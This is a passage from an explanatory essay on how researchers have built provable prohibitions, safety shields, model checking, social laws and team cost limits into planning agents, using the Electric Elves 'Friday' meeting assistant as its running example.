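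A prohibition can also clash with a requirement. By default, Scerri and colleagues have the agent obey the prohibition and miss the requirement, but designers can reverse this order. Either way, the agent can detect from F and N that it cannot satisfy every rule and notify the user of the possible conflict. Notifying the user is a sound way to repair a set of rules in advance, but it is less useful during a decision, when the user may be unable to reply.

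In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that can't find a policy whose side effects it knows are acceptable. The agent asks the user whether particular side effects are safe, aiming to ask about as few as possible before it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists. This helps when the agent has ruled out an action only because nobody has told it that the action is acceptable. If the user has deliberately forbidden every option, she must decide which rule to give up.

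More capable systems still face this problem. Jones, Wray and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, argue that even extensively trained AI systems will inevitably meet situations after deployment in which no course of action fully satisfies all their procedures, laws, norms and goals. They want agents in such cases to go beyond their trained policies and construct and evaluate new courses of action. That gives the agent much more discretion than Friday had, and users would need some other assurance about how the agent would use it.

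### What the constraints cost in practice

To test how constraints affect planning, Scerri and colleagues combined the rules that all the Electric Elves users had entered into ten distinct constraints. They added these one at a time to a version of the meeting model with 2,760 states. They also built three larger versions, with up to 4,400 states, in which Friday could make decisions more often. They averaged the results over five different orders of adding the constraints so that the choice of order would not affect them.

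With all ten constraints in force, the planner could discard 1,180 of the 2,760 states. In the remaining states, the average number of permitted actions fell from 3.289 to 2.476. The number of possible strategies fell to roughly the square root of the original number.

Adding safety rules cut total planning time by 28 per cent for the original model and by 53 per cent for the largest, because ignoring forbidden options saved far more time than it took to work out which ones to forbid. In this case, the results did not bear out Weld and Etzioni's worry that safety would demand too much computation.

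Even with ten constraints, Friday had a great many possible strategies, and no individual user was able or willing to supply ten. Friday still needed the MDP to choose among the permitted actions. Users could therefore state the few things that mattered to them and leave the rest to the MDP.

These measurements show how many options the rules removed, but not how much expected reward was lost. However many strategies the rules remove, they lower expected reward only if the best one is among them, and the size of the loss depends on how good the remaining strategies are. The loss can be very large. If a user forbade Friday ever to do anything but ask, it would have to ask and then wait indefinitely, which was by far the worst strategy in Scerri and colleagues' estimates for the office.

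The colleagues in the meeting room would bear much of that loss. Friday's rewards account for their time, but a constraint overrides the rewards, so the algorithm enforces a user's rule regardless of how much the rest of the team loses.

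## What does the guarantee leave out, and how have others dealt with it?

Pynadath and Tambe proved that, within its own model of the office, Friday would obey its user's prohibitions. The proof assumes that Friday correctly identifies the current state, which it often failed to do. Friday inferred from keyboard activity whether a user was at her desk, so it treated a user who was reading on paper as absent. Scerri and colleagues acknowledged that, despite its various sensing devices, Friday remained considerably uncertain about its user's intentions and even her location.

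### Misjudged states

Suppose a user tells Friday that when she is in her office, it must not announce that she will miss a meeting. She spends the half-hour before a meeting there, reading a printed paper. Friday detects no typing, records her as away, and makes the announcement, which is permitted in that state. The planner's policy obeys the rule in every state of the model, but Friday still breaks the user's rule because it is wrong about where she is.

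Friday could instead keep a probability for each state. Say, with invented numbers, that the user is in her office 80 per cent of the time, types during 70 per cent of five-minute intervals when she is there, and never types when she is out. After one interval without typing, the probability that she is in is

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.55.

She is still more likely to be in than out. After a second silent interval, if she has not moved and the intervals are independent, the figure falls to 0.26.

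A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) builds this reasoning into the planning. It adds to the ordinary model a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. The agent keeps a "belief" b, which is a probability for every state, and updates it after taking action a and observing o:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s).

The sum runs over all previous states s, and the sign ∝ means the agent scales the results to add up to 1. A policy now assigns an action to each belief instead of each state. Planning becomes much harder, since even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. Tambe's group turned to POMDPs after Electric Elves. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds* (2005), Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe tried to make them practical for personal assistants by limiting the calculation to beliefs that an assistant can reach.

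Even when an agent reasons with beliefs, somebody has to decide how much doubt is acceptable under a strict prohibition. In the example, the probability that the user is present never reaches exactly zero, however many silent intervals pass. If Friday may not announce her absence while there is any chance that she is there, it can never do so on this evidence.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) let the designer set that figure. They use a shield, a filter that blocks unsafe actions as the agent runs. They first build it for an agent that always knows its state. For each action in each state, they calculate the lowest probability of disaster the agent could achieve over a fixed number of steps after taking it. The shield permits the action if this probability is no higher than a limit, λ.

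They then add conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces the agent's single best guess about its state with a set of candidates. The method uses labelled examples to make the set large enough to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set. If Friday's set contained both "in her office" and "away", this kind of shield would block the announcement.

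Scarbro and colleagues tested the method in a simulation, with a small wheeled robot standing in for an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera. A neural network sorted each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. The new shield generally made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than a shield that used only the network's best guess. But larger sets of candidate states often left the robot with no action that was acceptable in all of them, and it got stuck. With sets built to contain the true state 95 per cent of the time, the robot completed its run more often than with the best-guess shield. At 99 per cent and above, it completed fewer runs, and some of the reduction in failures came from the robot getting stuck before it could fail.

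The mathematical guarantee is narrower than the experiment. Scarbro and colleagues proved that the probability of disaster within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, but only for an agent that perceives its state perfectly, starts safe and never gets stuck. With λ at 0.1, this limit is 96 per cent after 30 steps, which is a weak assurance. The limit is zero only if λ is zero, which is what Pynadath and Tambe required of every prohibition. Scarbro and colleagues left a similar proof for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that they collected their labelled images from random positions, while a shielded robot will meet some positions much more often than others.

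Their method has a practical advantage over a POMDP because it doesn't need a model of how each state produces observations. For Friday, that model would have to include how often each user reads on paper.

### Rechecking a plan after learning

Friday's constraints still held when the probabilities it learned changed, as long as its model already included every possible outcome. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Diana Gordon (2000) of the US Naval Research Laboratory responded to Weld and Etzioni's appeal by considering agents that change more than this, rewriting their own plans after people have put them to work. She thought Asimov's First Law was too general to program directly, and replaced it with specific properties that a computer could test, such as never deleting a user's file.

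In Gordon's system, a plan is a finite-state automaton, a set of states joined by arrows, each with a condition that must hold before the agent can follow it. The agent learns by changing the arrows or their conditions. Before anyone deploys the agent, a program called a model checker searches every state that the plan can reach. It either confirms that a property holds or produces a counterexample. The agent repeats the check after each change to its plan. If the new plan fails, the agent uses the counterexample to choose a different change or a repair.

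Repeated checking can take too long, especially with several agents. Gordon's main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover either collects samples or delivers them to the other, which either receives them or takes them to the lander. The lander transmits data, pauses or receives samples. These states give the team 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049.

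Gordon reduced the work of rechecking by proving in advance that certain changes to a plan cannot break certain classes of property. For example, suppose a change only removes possible sequences of actions. If no sequence in the old plan deletes a user's file, no sequence in the new plan does either, so the agent has nothing to recheck. For changes without such a proof, Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only what the change might have affected. In her experiments, one of these was up to half a billion times faster than rechecking the whole plan.

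Pynadath and Tambe avoided rechecking by applying the constraints during planning, so each new policy already obeys the prohibitions. This works only if the agent plans with a Markov decision process and has the resources to compute a new policy when its model changes. Gordon's method can check a plan from any source, including a human designer or simulated evolution, and can test how several agents behave together. It only finds faults, though, and Gordon left the question of how to repair them to later research.

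Neither method protects people from an outcome missing from the model. If the model omits the possibility that a message never reaches the user's phone, Friday's planner will not avoid the resulting harm and a model checker will not find it.

Later researchers have built formal reasoning into training. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) describes two such methods. One is probabilistic shielding, and the other trains a neural network to produce a "certificate", a function that engineers can check to prove that the system stays within safe limits.

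### Rules for a whole team

Gordon recounts a 1991 accident in which a helpful change by one party harmed many others. Electric utilities in New York were struggling to meet demand, so the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to the local grid. This overloaded the grid, and AT&T lost power. Its regional network failed, the failure spread across the country, and air traffic stopped. People decided to connect the generators, but Gordon expected software agents to take over such adjustments.

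Each of Friday's constraints applied to the policy of a single agent. Suppose one user has forbidden meetings at noon. Her Friday will never postpone a meeting until then, but the Friday of a colleague who is running late may postpone the same meeting to noon. If her Friday's model leaves this out, the guarantee is wrong. If the model includes it, the planner may find that no policy can satisfy her rule, because her agent can't control what the other one does.

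In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) wanted rules that every agent obeys and can count on the others to obey. In one of their examples, robots keep to the right of a path, which prevents head-on collisions without negotiation or a central controller. Formally, a social law is a set of pairs, each made up of an action and a condition under which no agent may take it. A stricter law leaves each agent with fewer actions but makes the results of the remaining actions more predictable.

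They worked out this trade-off for robots on a square grid with n rows and n columns. A very strict law makes all the robots follow one another along a single winding route through every position. They never collide, but a robot may have to follow the route for up to about n² steps to reach a nearby point. A more flexible law divides the grid into large blocks. Robots travel between blocks on one-way routes, and whichever robot reaches a junction first has priority. Special rules govern movement within each block.

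Under the flexible law, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes t + 2n steps, plus a term that becomes negligible by comparison as the grid grows. On a large grid, a trip of n steps therefore takes about 3n. This result holds only if the robots can detect others one position away and their number grows no faster than in proportion to the square root of n.

Shoham and Tennenholtz also asked whether a computer could design such laws. A law must let every agent get from any important state to any other, whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey it. They proved that finding such a law is NP-complete in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. However, designers need to solve the problem only once for each system, and it becomes easier under certain restrictions.

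A social law could have stopped every Friday agent from moving a meeting to noon, but it would also have stopped people who were happy to meet at noon from doing so. Pynadath and Tambe's constraints let each user have her own rules, but her colleagues' agents were not required to follow them.

Tambe returned to the problem with a different group in *Asimovian Multiagents* (Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues, 2006). The paper describes itself as the first to use Asimov's first two laws to guarantee the behaviour of teams that mix people and agents. It cites the 2001 paper, which had already addressed the First Law in such a team. Friday had no ranking between avoiding harm and obeying orders, but the 2006 paper adds the Second Law, obedience to human orders, which raises the question of what an agent should do when an order would cause harm.

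Schurr and colleagues also dropped the Electric Elves designers' assumption that a user's answers are always right. In the later work, both people and agents may be mistaken about the world, and an agent must detect and resolve its uncertainty while obeying the laws. The group applied the laws in two settings and needed a different concrete definition of harm in each.

Another approach is to limit the harm that the team causes as a whole. Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration*, studied agents that learn by trial and error. They published a shorter account as *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (2025). Each unsafe event, such as a collision, has a cost c of 1, and the expected total must stay within a limit l:

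E[ Σ γᵗ × c(sₜ, uₜ) ] ≤ l.

Here uₜ is the combination of all the agents' actions at time t, and γ discounts later costs. The training program subtracts a penalty from the agents' reward, increases the penalty while the team is over the limit, and reduces it towards zero once the team complies.

A team limit allows more flexibility than separate limits. Suppose ten rovers share a limit of 20 collisions. A rover working in a crowded spot might have five while the others have almost none, and the team would still be well within its limit. If each rover instead had its own limit of 2, that rover would exceed it.

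In simulations, rovers had to gather in groups of three or four at points of interest without hitting one another. Aydeniz and colleagues' methods earned about as much reward as training without constraints and halved the collision penalties. The team limit worked better than individual limits when there were more rovers. In two games against a learning opponent, the two kinds of limit showed no significant difference. Part of the benefit came from a bonus for unfamiliar observations. Without it, constrained agents sometimes avoided collisions by standing still and failed at their task.

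This guarantee is much weaker than Friday's prohibitions. Agents collide while they are learning, and the limit allows some collisions even afterwards. These collisions could all damage the same rover without exceeding the team's limit. In a team that includes people, a member who kept getting hurt would have good reason to object.

### Harms that nobody wrote down

A constraint protects only the interests that someone has written into it. In their retrospective on Electric Elves, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues list privacy and office social norms among the project's main lessons. The agents could cause problems with both even when they behaved exactly as their designers intended.

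The web page that showed users' whereabouts put their privacy at risk, and the speaker auctions revealed information too. Scerri and colleagues describe a display on which users could watch bids arrive. In one auction, it showed that a researcher named Jay Modi was able but unwilling to give the presentation, which people usually convey more tactfully. The constraints on meetings could not have prevented either disclosure, because the meeting model recorded where the user was but not what her colleagues knew about her.

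Users also manipulated the Elves. A user who understood how Friday judged lateness could stay at her desk to get it to delay a meeting, without having to ask her colleagues. Friday would have broken none of her rules, even though the others would have lost time.

In *User-Agent Value Alignment*, presented at a 2002 AAAI symposium, Shapiro and Shachter considered the agent's motives instead of a list of forbidden actions. They treated the user as someone who delegates work to an agent with different values and a much narrower view of the world, and asked what it would take for her to trust it. If the agent's values lead it to do what the user would want, she does not need to foresee every case.

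This would help with harms to the user that she forgot to mention, but it would not protect her colleagues. If she would rather stay at her desk, a Friday agent that delays her meeting serves her wishes very well, even though her colleagues have to wait. Somebody still has to decide how much her colleagues' time and privacy count.

Researchers at the time saw these approaches as related. Gordon, by then publishing as Gordon-Spears, cited Pynadath and Tambe, Shapiro and Shachter, and Shoham and Tennenholtz together in *Asimov's Laws* (2002). The citation shows that she knew of their work, though not that it changed her methods.

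Researchers have more recently tried writing broader rules. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes tests in which an AI model judges whether an instruction is desirable in a given situation, with or without a written "constitution" to guide it. The paper compares the model's judgements with people's and examines the trade-off between specific and universal rules. A broad rule may cover a case its writer never imagined. But the model has to interpret such a rule, whereas Pynadath and Tambe's proof depends on a test that gives a definite yes or no for every state.

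Some also object to putting the duty of safety on the agent at all. In law, a robot is a product, so its owner or manufacturer answers for the damage it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set it up badly or failed to supervise it. On this view, the first rule should bind people, who should not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machines meets the highest legal and professional standards. They should plan for lost signals and other foreseeable faults, keep records that investigators can use, and make sure control can pass smoothly between the robot and a person. In the Elves' office, this would make the designers responsible for deciding to publish people's whereabouts, whatever rules the users had written.

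The objection is right about responsibility, but the constraints still let users limit what Friday did on its own. A user who knew that she often read on paper could forbid Friday to announce her absence without asking her. That rule would hold even when Friday had inferred that she was out, and she could set it without waiting for the designers to improve the sensors.
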